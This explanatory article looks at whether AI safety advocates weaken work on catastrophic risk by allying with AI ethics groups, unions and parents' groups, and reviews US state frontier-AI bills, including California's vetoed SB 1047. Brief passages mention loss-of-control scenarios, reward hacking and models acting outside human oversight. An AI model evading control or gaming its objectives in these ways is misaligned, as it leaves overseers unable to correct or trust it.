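# The fear that broad AI coalitions weaken work on catastrophic risk

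## AI ethics advocates, AI safety advocates and what joining forces can mean

AI safety advocates and AI ethics advocates are the two best-known groups pressing governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety advocates are people and organizations whose first concern is catastrophic risk, the risk that AI contributes to mass death or damage on a very large scale, including through loss of human control. AI ethics advocates are concerned first with harm already happening, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploitation and deception. Both want to constrain many of the same companies, which gives them a reason to campaign together. But some AI safety advocates fear that alliances with AI ethics advocates, unions, parents' groups or artists would harm their own cause more than help it.

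### What each camp worries about

In August 2024 police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. A sheriff's office employee had run grainy surveillance photos through a facial recognition program, which returned Dillon as a possible match, and a restaurant worker then picked his photo out of a line-up. Prosecutors dropped the charges. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represents Dillon, points out in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) that a false match usually looks like the suspect, so the line-up could easily mislead the witness. The group counts 15 people in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested in this way, and says that tests repeatedly find higher rates of false matches for people of colour, women, and older and younger people.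 AI ethics advocates see Dillon's case as typical, because an institution trusted a flawed tool too much and harmed an identifiable person.

AI safety advocates typically worry about harms that have not yet had victims. In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This account comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park in England and was guided by more than 100 experts. According to the report, nobody knows how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hinder would-be attackers. The report also describes "loss of control", scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence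 published before December 2025, the experts judged that AI systems could not yet operate this way but were improving in relevant skills, such as working autonomously.

AI ethics advocates can usually cite an event, while AI safety advocates often have to cite a possibility that a test failed to rule out. Much of their disagreement is about how much weight the second kind of evidence deserves.

### Where the camps came from

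Both fields have older roots, but they began to take their present form in the mid-2010s, when companies and governments started using AI systems, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). AI ethics drew on applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Its two main academic conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), date from 2018.

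Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could end humanity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned this philosophical concern into an engineering agenda of five problems, including "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate where effort and money do the most good, heavily shaped the field and made preventing human extinction a moral priority.

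The two research communities have had little to do with each other. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. That figure is uncertain because the sorting relied on keywords, and about half of the researchers with two or more papers had mixed the two vocabularies in their work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model rate how far each of 3,555 papers engaged with the other field, and checked the unusual cases by hand. They found that 95.4% did not engage substantially. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's framing outright, and ethics papers were about four times as likely to do so as safety papers. These studies suggest that researchers in the two fields mostly ignore each other and are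 rarely openly hostile, though campaigners may behave differently.

### The quarrel since 2023

Hostility was easier to find in public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer technology away from extreme large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter gathered over 30,000 signatures, but it angered some of the researchers whose work it cited, including Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google. Ignoring active harms, she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, is "a privilege that some of us don't have". Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and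 nuclear war as a global priority. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signers. The company heads' signatures did little to reassure critics who already suspected that talk of extinction served the companies.

In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) listed each side's complaints about the other. AI ethics advocates accused AI safety advocates of believing the industry's hype, assigning probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, and coming from a narrow and privileged social group. AI safety advocates replied that their critics dismissed the possibility of uncontrollable AI with insults ("fearmongering", "fetish") instead of arguments. They also said that if a catastrophe is coming, working only on biased algorithms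 is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

Bristow and colleagues found two real disagreements behind the insults. The first is factual. AI safety advocates generally think that if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while AI ethics advocates think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. The second concerns values. AI safety work leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics work gives priority to the people most burdened today. Someone could change their mind about the factual question and keep the same priorities, which is one reason new evidence about AI capabilities does not settle the dispute by itself.

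Many AI ethics advocates fear that talk of extinction draws attention, money and talent away from people whom AI is harming now, which is the opposite of what AI safety advocates fear. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, a position paper from the European digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch, adds that a focus on extinction suits AI companies because it doesn't interfere with their present business.

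AlgorithmWatch cites a 2023 tally showing that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. This gives the complaint some support, but it does not establish an imbalance without a matching figure for AI ethics, and Bristow and colleagues record that some AI safety advocates dispute that one exists. Either way, the two fears are similar, because each camp suspects that attention and money are limited and that the other camp is taking its share.

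The labels "ethics" and "safety" also oversimplify people's views. AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making them the sole focus. Bristow and colleagues note that both camps distrust companies' promises to behave responsibly, want firm regulation, and support many of the same policy proposals. People fight hardest for their main concern when time is short, but that concern is a poor guide to which bills they would be content to see pass.

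### Coalition, text and message

People who argue about whether to "broaden" AI safety can mean at least three things. In a broad coalition, groups with different priorities campaign together. A broad text is a bill or declaration that covers many issues. A broad message presents many issues to the public in advertisements, speeches and interviews. The three often occur together, but they don't have to.

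*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) is broad in all three ways. It carries the names of more than 900 people, including Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, as well as those of 313 organisations. Its 33 principles range from a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that exceeds people across most domains) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, through psychological testing of chatbots, to labels on AI-generated content. The public message was at least as broad. In *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the president of the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, talks about harmed children, lost jobs and the power of a handful of billionaires.

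Even this declaration left out some of its backers' demands. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, backed it and attached a statement with eight further demands, including stronger collective bargaining and copyright protection. Neither of these became one of the 33 principles. A partner can therefore join a coalition without putting most of its own demands in the shared document.

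The Future of Life Institute also promotes a Statement on Superintelligence, whose early signers included Bengio, Hinton, Bannon, Rice and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Its backers are about as mixed a group as the declaration's, yet the statement makes one demand, a prohibition on superintelligence. Four documents fill the possible combinations:

| | Narrow text | Broad text |
|---|---|---|
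| Narrow coalition | The 2023 extinction statement: scientists, company heads and other experts behind one sentence | The AlgorithmWatch paper: one organisation, with a programme covering discrimination, elections, data centres, working conditions and long-term risk |
| Broad coalition | The Statement on Superintelligence: scientists, broadcasters, faith leaders and former officials behind one demand | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*: unions, churches, conservatives and progressives behind 33 principles |

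None of these is a bill, and signing a declaration is easy compared with bargaining over a law, but the distinction still applies to legislation. A lawmaker can write a package bill, which combines several AI subjects so that they pass or fail together, without any coalition having asked for it. A group can also run advertisements about children and chatbots while its lobbyists push a bill on a different subject. The failure of a broad bill therefore counts against broad coalitions only if a coalition made the bill broad.

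### What the bills contain

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models. Laws usually define it by the computing power used in training, by cost, or by the developer's revenue. A frontier-only bill places duties only on the developers of these models and covers only catastrophic risk. By the summer of 2026, three American states had laws that roughly fit this pattern: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes them as sharing one template. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) starts from a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

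Such laws usually contain some mix of four duties:

- Published safety frameworks. The company writes down how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Under the Illinois law, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises it, a large developer must also carry the framework out and update it every year. The company chooses most of the content, and the law holds it to what it wrote.
- Incident reports. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).
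- Independent audits. Outside reviewers check the company's conduct. This is the least common of the four: Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois requires annual audits while California and New York do not. The Illinois audits begin in 2028.
- Whistleblower protection. Employees who raise the alarm get a confidential channel and a shield against retaliation.

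Work on catastrophic risk is not sharply separated from other AI policy. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) shows that, besides addressing catastrophic risk, SB 53 created a consortium to design "CalCompute", a public computing service for research that has little to do with preventing catastrophe.

Harm-focused bills start from a particular use of AI. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) observed that while some states were considering frontier bills, others turned to companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. Harm-focused bills also usually rely on different tools from frontier bills. A bias assessment requires a company to test whether its system treats people worse because of race, sex, age or disability, for example when it ranks job applicants. People get a notice that an automated system helped decide their case, sometimes with an explanation of how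 to appeal. Content rules require labels on synthetic images, forbid sexual deepfakes, or limit what a chatbot may say to a child.

Bias bills often place duties on whoever uses an AI system as well as on whoever built it. They can cover hospitals, landlords, banks and any employer with hiring software, while a frontier-only bill may bind only a handful of very large developers. Many more organisations therefore have a reason to lobby over the wording of a bias bill.

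### How a US bill dies, and what preemption is

A bill in the US Congress has to survive several stages, and opponents can stop it at any of them. Most bills die in committee, often because the chair never schedules a vote. Others lose on the floor of either chamber, or never get a floor vote because the leadership doesn't call one. In the Senate a simple majority can pass a bill, but it normally takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and reach that vote, so a contested bill needs support from both parties unless one of them holds 60 seats. The House and Senate must then agree on identical wording. The president can still veto the bill, and only a two-thirds vote in both chambers overrides a veto. A bill that has not passed when the two-year Congress ends has to start again.

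State legislatures work in much the same way, though most have no 60-vote threshold, and governors can also veto bills. The California legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, or it can forbid states to regulate the subject at all, even if the federal law puts little in place of the state rules. A preemption clause can therefore wipe out both laws on frontier AI and laws on AI bias, whatever their supporters think of one another. States can also restrict local regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Illinois law bars local governments from writing their own AI rules.

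## The argument that broad coalitions weaken work on catastrophic risk

The fear of broad coalitions rests on three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that adding other aims to a frontier-only bill turns it into a package bill with more opponents. The second is that a group's political capital, its limited stock of money, staff time, favours and lawmakers' attention, drifts towards issues with more voters behind them. The third is that Republicans will start to oppose work on catastrophic risk once people associate it with left-wing causes. The first two claims describe forms of dilution, the loss of strength, priority or attention that catastrophic-risk provisions suffer when someone adds other aims. Losing Republican support doesn't require a shared bill or budget, because a shared label may be enough.

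Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes about the politics of AI, and his essays are central to much of the debate. He wants federal rules for frontier models, so he disagrees with AI safety advocates mostly about tactics.

### How added clauses could cost a bill votes

Spelled out, the claim about votes has four steps:

1. A frontier-only bill gives few organisations a reason to fight it.
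2. AI safety advocates look for partners, who want clauses of their own in return for their support.
3. The new clauses bind more businesses and offend more lawmakers.
4. The bill loses more votes than it gains, or its sponsors buy votes back by cutting the frontier duties.

Some of these steps are weaker than they look. A frontier-only bill binds few developers, but they are very rich. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Coalition partners also don't always insist on their own clauses. The AFL-CIO's technology institute backed the Pro-Human AI Declaration without getting all the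 clauses it wanted.

Leicht's main worry is that frontier duties would be cut from a broad coalition's bill. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, written in autumn 2025, he imagined a "Christmas tree" bill, with something for everyone, that combined a popular core about children or jobs with frontier duties. Leading the Future might be unable to defeat such a bill, because too many voters want the core. But it could still get clauses removed that few voters care about, and the frontier duties would be the obvious target. Leicht sees little reason to think that unions and parents' groups would risk their own law to save these duties if dropping them satisfied the industry or one awkward lawmaker. He also fears that partners could come to regard AI safety advocates as a liability who attract hostile lobbyists, and stop inviting them to planning calls, though he wrote that this was not happening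 yet.

On this account the broad bill passes, and its passage hides the damage. Anyone who counted only dead bills would miss it.

Leicht also distinguishes stopping a bill from writing one. A broad alliance can block a proposal that all its members dislike, even if their reasons differ. But in *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), Leicht finds that the members share rhetoric but agree on little of substance about what Congress should do instead. If he is right, a coalition's record of defeating bad bills is weak evidence that it can pass a good one.

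Alex McCoy, who heads left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, gives the opposite advice. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026), McCoy argues that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that the organised constituencies that take part will shape the result, so a group that stays out of ordinary politics will find its concerns missing from the law. ("Normies" is slang for people outside the AI safety world.) John Sherman, a former television producer who is president of the AI Risk Network, describes AI safety as a set of islands in need of an ocean to connect them. Transformer cites in support a 2025 poll by Seismic in which existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. An issue ranked that low may need allies to be included in negotiations.

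McCoy and Leicht agree that catastrophic risk has few voters behind it. They disagree about what coalition partners would do under pressure, and neither gives an example of a partner that had to choose between its own clause and someone else's.

Gabriel Alfour, who originated a campaign on extinction risk by the group ControlAI, questions the shared premise. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), he argues that most lawmakers and members of the public have never heard the case about superintelligence and extinction. If so, AI safety advocates could win some support by explaining the issue to lawmakers directly, before they bargain with anybody. However, a lawmaker who finds the case convincing may still avoid a politically risky vote, so getting lawmakers to listen is only part of what McCoy thinks constituencies provide.

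### An invented vote count

Suppose that a bill that covers only frontier AI has 55 sure votes in the US Senate, five short of the 60 it needs to end debate. Its sponsor could add a clause on chatbots for children, which would gain 8 votes and lose 2, or a clause on hiring software, which would gain 4 and lose 9.

| Version of the invented bill | Votes | Reaches 60? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier duties only | 55 | No |
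| With the chatbot clause | 55 + 8 − 2 = 61 | Yes |
| With the hiring clause | 55 + 4 − 9 = 50 | No |
| With both clauses | 55 + 12 − 11 = 56 | No |

The last row assumes that the two clauses influence different senators' votes. The labels and numbers are both arbitrary, and the hiring clause might be the popular one in another legislature.

The effect of broadening a bill depends on which clause is added. The chatbot clause and the hiring clause each add one subject, but the first gives the bill enough votes and the second loses it votes. A sponsor who accepted every partner's clause would have 56 votes, slightly more than the narrow bill but still not enough. Asking only whether to broaden the bill is therefore of little use to a sponsor, who needs to know which senators each clause would win or lose.

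Leicht's worry fits the same example. Suppose the sponsor has added the chatbot clause and reached 61 votes. Under pressure from industry, three of the eight newcomers then threaten to leave unless the frontier duties are removed, which would leave 58. The sponsor can get back to 61 by cutting the duties, provided the original supporters stay. If enough of those supporters would withdraw over the cut, it would not save the bill, so the duties survive. If most would settle for a children's bill, the sponsor cuts the duties and the bill passes. An AI safety group that joins a package therefore needs some senators, or some partners, who would rather have no bill than one without the group's clause.

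The number of votes the narrow bill starts with also matters. If it had 62, it would pass on its own, and its sponsor would have little reason to reopen the text for anyone.

### How effort could drift to other causes

In a hypothetical campaign shared by a union, a parents' group and an AI safety organisation, lawmakers ask what voters want, and voters talk about jobs and children. The campaign's leaders spend the next month on issues where they can win. The AI safety organisation keeps contributing money and staff, but the alliance eventually gets a law about something other than catastrophic risk. Lawmakers then announce that they have dealt with AI and turn to other business.

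This is a loss only if the total stock of political capital is roughly fixed, the law about something else does little against catastrophic risk, and the AI safety organisation cannot reserve some of its own staff for its own bill. If a partner brings more money and attention than it takes, the organisation could still gain from having a smaller share of a larger effort.

Leicht developed the claim most fully in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were about to publish a general-audience book and the protest group PauseAI was gaining support. Leicht argues that complicated arguments about misuse and loss of control have not created a popular movement, so organisers would have to recruit people through their existing feelings about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies. Recruits would keep those feelings after joining,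 and when leaders struggled to say what members should do about catastrophic risk, the movement would turn to simpler, related causes. Leicht calls this movement capture and says it would end in "an everything bagel of populist commitments".

Leicht argues that AI safety is unusually exposed to capture because its demands keep changing. Members of a movement judge success by specific demands and can feel betrayed when leaders drop them. But nobody yet knows which rules would reduce catastrophic risk the most, and technical change keeps overturning earlier answers. In Leicht's examples, a movement organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a legal threshold of about 10^25 operations of training computation, would have been stuck with a basically unworkable demand by 2025. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union could unite people with very different motives because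 it had one fixed goal, and Leicht notes that their support did not transfer to another issue after the referendum.

A visible measure of progress might help a movement change its demands without losing its purpose. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because anyone can check whether road deaths are falling. Extinction risk has no similar measure, so lawmakers could satisfy a broad coalition's general wish for "AI regulation" with rules that do little about catastrophe, and few of the coalition's members would notice.

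Part of this argument would apply even without a coalition, since a group made up entirely of people worried about extinction would also struggle to abandon an outdated threshold. A broad coalition makes things worse only when it brings in rival demands that are easier to explain and win.

Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, shares the concern. Nguyen told Transformer that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" with a poor grasp of the situation, and gave the example of data centres' water use, where the two sides cannot agree on the facts. PauseAI US tries to avoid capture by setting a condition for joining. Felix de Simone, an organising director there, says that people may join for any reason so long as they accept the group's proposed solutions. This keeps the demand narrow while the membership broadens, but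 it does not solve Leicht's other problem, because a group that recruits people to a fixed demand will find it hard to change.

Another reply is that work on present harms can produce rules that also help against catastrophe. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* (November 2025) gives the example of California's AB 1064, a bill on children's chatbots. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, lobbied for the bill, which originally would have required AI developers to have their models audited for safety. Danny Weiss, the group's chief advocacy officer, compares this to crash-testing a child's car seat. If applied broadly, such audits could also check whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons, or whether people might lose control of it.

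The bill is a good example of both overlap and its fragility. Weiss preferred the original to the "watered-down" version, which the governor vetoed anyway. A ban on marketing emotionally attached chatbots to children, which Common Sense Media has also promoted, would do almost nothing about weapons. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that he would prefer federal transparency and auditing rules for frontier companies, with risks to children covered by the same rules. He worries that separate laws for separate risks would place conflicting demands on companies and leave gaps.

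*We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and traces both present harms and possible existential harms to one root cause, the power of AI companies. If that is right, money spent on curbing the companies is never diverted from work on existential risk. But one reader who replied to McCoy and Sherman's arguments in Transformer objected that loss of control means an AI system acting against its overseers, which is a different problem from companies having too much power. A rule that breaks up a powerful company could leave several smaller ones racing to build the same system, while an audit rule could help with both problems. Whether an alliance draws effort away from catastrophic risk therefore depends on which remedy it pursues.

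### One word for several problems

Some of the drift may begin with how people use the term "AI safety". For years a small group used it as an informal name for work on catastrophic risk. By early 2024 officials and companies were using it for much more. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, a March article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2024) pointed to the new US AI Safety Institute, whose mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

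Yudkowsky told Albergotti that different problems need different names, and that the project of keeping AI from killing everyone should not share a name with the project of making banks' algorithms lend fairly. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, gave similar but milder advice: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." An unnamed person who had attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee that week worried that if one term covers both bioweapons and content moderation, conservatives might come to hear "AI safety" as "woke AI".

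Yudkowsky and Alondra Nelson also disagreed about who had changed the meaning of "safety". Yudkowsky guessed that people working on AI bias, many of whom he said had been scornful of extinction risk, were stretching the term to kill work against extinction. He offered no evidence for that motive. Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that academic researchers and company trust-and-safety teams had always used the term broadly, and that Britain's new AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it. She also said that issues under the broader definition, such as young people's mental health, fraud against older people and surveillance of workers, each had some support in both parties, which suggests that a broad definition need not be left-wing.

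The researcher Andrew Critch uses the term "conflationary alliance" for a group of people who support something under a single name but mean different things by it. Critch (2023), in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, argued from anecdotes that people use "consciousness" for quite different inner experiences without realising how far they differ, which allows a broad alliance to form around its value. *Conflationary Alliances*, Critch's introduction to the idea, gives the simpler example of people with different notions of justice teaming up to fight for it. Critch suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may work the same way.

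Members of such an alliance face a continual tension, because clarifying what "safety" means helps them think but can also destroy their sense of being on the same team. If a legislature passes a rule on labelling synthetic images and calls it an AI safety law, some members get what they wanted, while those who got nothing look disloyal if they say so. Political capital can shift from some members' goals to others' in this way even when no partner intends it.

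The introduction says that Critch personally avoids such alliances except when willing to acknowledge openly that people mean different things by the word and that all the meanings deserve to be taken seriously. A coalition can also list its concerns separately instead of uniting them under one word, as the Pro-Human AI Declaration roughly does. Because a wide alliance can use precise language, the Future of Life Institute's support for the declaration fits Aguirre's 2024 advice better than it first seems.

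### How the issue could come to belong to one party

One argument against broad coalitions is that they cause partisan coding, in which voters and politicians come to see an issue as belonging to one party. Neither American party has a settled position on catastrophic risk, but many conservatives regard work on bias, diversity and content moderation as left-wing. If AI safety advocates share a platform or a name with that work, the argument goes, conservatives will extend their distrust of it to catastrophic risk. A contested Senate bill would then struggle to get 60 votes, and each time power changed hands, the winners would have a reason to undo their predecessors' AI policy.

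For that reason, some effective altruists recommend a neutral relationship with AI ethics. They would not form a shared movement with it, but they would also avoid appearing to oppose it or compete with it for attention.

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, makes a related case with a story about an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. Between television appearances, she posts constantly about zoning reform. Her audience starts to wonder how real the asteroid is, and to treat it as one more political cause. The essay separates "load-bearing" politics, such as laws and treaties on AI, from "hobby politics", meaning opinions about housing, immigration or the Middle East. It argues that hobby politics uses up credibility the whole movement shares. It cites climate change as an issue that became partisan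 despite being described in universal language.

Its author proposes three rules. AI safety organisations should take no positions on unrelated subjects and make no endorsements, except perhaps ones about AI safety. People in public-facing roles should keep their other causes to themselves. And the movement should cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

The essay makes a weaker case against working with AI ethics advocates than its title suggests. It mainly criticizes how leading figures use their social media accounts, so it supports a rule against gratuitous opinions far better than a rule against allies. A union that wants limits on automated dismissals is asking for an AI law, and if senators allied with the union supplied the last five votes for a frontier bill, working with it would be necessary by the essay's own test.

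Other effective altruists think the effort is futile. They argue that AI affects nearly every part of society, so careful phrasing cannot keep it out of party politics. Technology leaders have already aligned with the right, and they expect the left to naturally take up demands to regulate big business. They also expect another movement to replace AI safety advocates who refuse to work with the left. This reply addresses only the claim about partisanship. Even if polarization is certain, an extra clause can still lose votes and a coalition can divert staff time.

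Timing also matters more than the reply implies. A party split in five years does less harm than one next year if Congress passes a law in the meantime.

A reader who replied to *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argued that avoiding the left has already done harm. The reader said that people worried about AI but wary of the left went to work for AI companies, which ended up racing one another and working with the government, and that these people would have learned to distrust the commercial motive if they had joined the left. Another participant answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, so an alliance would tie AI safety advocates to people who reject their central premise that the technology is becoming extremely powerful. This participant added that most people at AI companies are apolitical engineers whom no left-wing movement would have kept away. The first reader replied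 that the left is broad and includes some people who fear extinction. Neither side had much evidence about what would have happened otherwise, but declining an alliance also has consequences, and people who warn about coalitions seldom consider them.

Some evidence suggests that concerns about AI have not sorted completely by party, and that advocates' choice of allies is not the main cause of the sorting. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes growing concern on the populist right about both immediate harms and long-term threats. But the same publication's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* presents a White House framework for federal AI legislation as an attempt to split the coalition. It notes that the framework took up child safety and data centres, which matter to Republican voters, but neglected algorithmic bias, biological risk and loss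 of control. Here the administration was choosing which concerns belonged to its own side, and it left out catastrophic risk along with bias.

Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, a hostile article about a state bill called HB 286, also complicates the partisan claim. The bill combined child-protection rules with duties on frontier developers. The article's headline accuses leftist activists of using children to smuggle AI regulation into Republican states, and its body dismisses the child-safety part as window dressing. According to the partisan claim, the left-wing label comes from the partner issue, but here the writer applied it to the frontier duties, and the partner issue was one that conservatives like. One attack article can't show how voters or legislators saw the bill, but it does show that opponents can make the accusation even when a bill has no bias clause.

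Another reader, commenting in Transformer, distinguished whether AI safety advocates should engage the public from how they should do it, two questions that the debate tends to conflate. The reader wanted public engagement but feared that the strategies McCoy and Sherman favour would create a "lefty-activist omnicause" unable to move a right-wing administration. The reader was in effect arguing for a more varied coalition, and proposed speaking to the populist right in its own language, about people who lose their jobs and can no longer improve their lives through work.

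### Leicht's alternative

Leicht rejects a mass movement for AI safety but wants more organisations in the field, specifically many narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency on an issue it cares about. He praises Encode, a youth advocacy group that has campaigned for legislation against child sexual abuse material, and suggests similar groups for workers and artists. Such groups could give AI safety advocates political support in particular fights. He thinks a narrow group is harder to capture, and that its mistakes would do less damage to organisations working on catastrophic risk because the public would not see it as an AI safety group.

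Leicht has even argued for using a popular issue to open a wider debate. After a teenager's suicide and a lawsuit against OpenAI, he warned in *AI & Child Safety* against settling for age checks and parental controls. He wanted lawmakers to ask how increasingly persuasive systems should treat all their users. This is in tension with his warning soon afterwards that most laws driven by child safety would do nothing to reduce frontier risk. The two positions are compatible if he was first expressing a hope about what lawmakers could do with the opportunity and later predicting what they would do, but an advocate deciding whether to join a child-safety campaign would get different advice from each.

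In the autumn of 2025, Leicht also urged AI safety advocates to bargain with the people who want AI to develop faster. The advocates would accept preemption of some state AI laws in exchange for strong, narrow federal rules for frontier models. He acknowledged that if they showed themselves willing to negotiate and the deal collapsed, it would hurt them within their existing coalition. By July 2026, he had concluded in *The Flood* that most of that coalition would never accept such a trade. Under his plan, advocates who avoided a broad alliance would be giving priority to another one, whose members would want their own concessions.

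*The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a looser arrangement, "supportive non-coordination". People on the left and right would work on AI in their own ways, help one another where they could, and not pretend to share the same politics. This would suit protests and public education, but passing a law is harder without coordination because somebody has to settle the text.

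### What would count as evidence

A failed package bill proves little on its own, because there is rarely a comparable frontier-only bill that faced the same legislature and the same opponents. Sponsors also tend to seek extra supporters when a bill is already in trouble, so broad bills could fail more often than narrow ones even if every added clause had helped. Successes can mislead too, since a narrow law may have passed because a broad coalition supported it and agreed to keep its other demands out of the text.

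The order of events can partly show why lawmakers opposed a bill. A particular clause is a plausible cause if they accepted the frontier duties and turned against the bill only after the clause went in, but not if they objected to those duties from the start. It also matters whether a coalition or a lawmaker acting alone inserted the clause.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
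| Added aims cost a bill votes | Former supporters leave and name the new clause, or negotiators cut the frontier duties to save the rest | The new clause brings in the deciding votes and the frontier duties survive, or comparable frontier-only bills fail without any added aims |
| Effort drifts to more popular issues | Budgets and lobbying records show AI safety groups spending less on catastrophic risk after joining, or partners let the frontier duties go without a fight | Partners spend their own money and favours on frontier duties, or a law passed for another reason requires testing that also covers catastrophic risk |
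| Association makes the issue partisan | One party's support falls after a visible alliance with left-wing causes, and holds up where no such alliance exists | Both parties' support survives the alliance, or the split follows a president's position or industry spending instead |

Effort is the hardest of these to observe. Votes are public and pollsters can ask about parties, but few organisations publish how their staff divide their time, and there is no record when a lobbyist saves a favour for another bill.

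## California's SB 1047: a frontier-only bill that was vetoed

SB 1047 is the best-known frontier-only AI bill that failed. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both chambers of the California legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. If added aims are what cause AI bills to fail, a frontier-only bill should have had a fair chance. One of Newsom's stated reasons for the veto was that the bill covered too little, which is a problem for the view that a narrow bill is the safe choice.

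### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill also covered developers who fine-tuned (further trained) a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the dollar ones. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), no model existing in June 2024 was large enough to qualify, and the most advanced had used roughly a tenth of the computing threshold.

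The duties all concerned "critical harm", which meant one of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime, such as one requiring intent or gross negligence, if a person did it
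- other harms to public safety of comparable severity

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

The bill required developers to secure a covered model against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with testing procedures before training it. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill also required annual outside audits from 2026, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and protection for whistleblowers. Companies renting out very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

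The state's Attorney General could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, the penalty could be up to $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one, on top of any damages. The court would decide whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", partly by comparing its protocol with those of similar companies. A developer that fully followed its own protocol could therefore still lose if the protocol was too weak.

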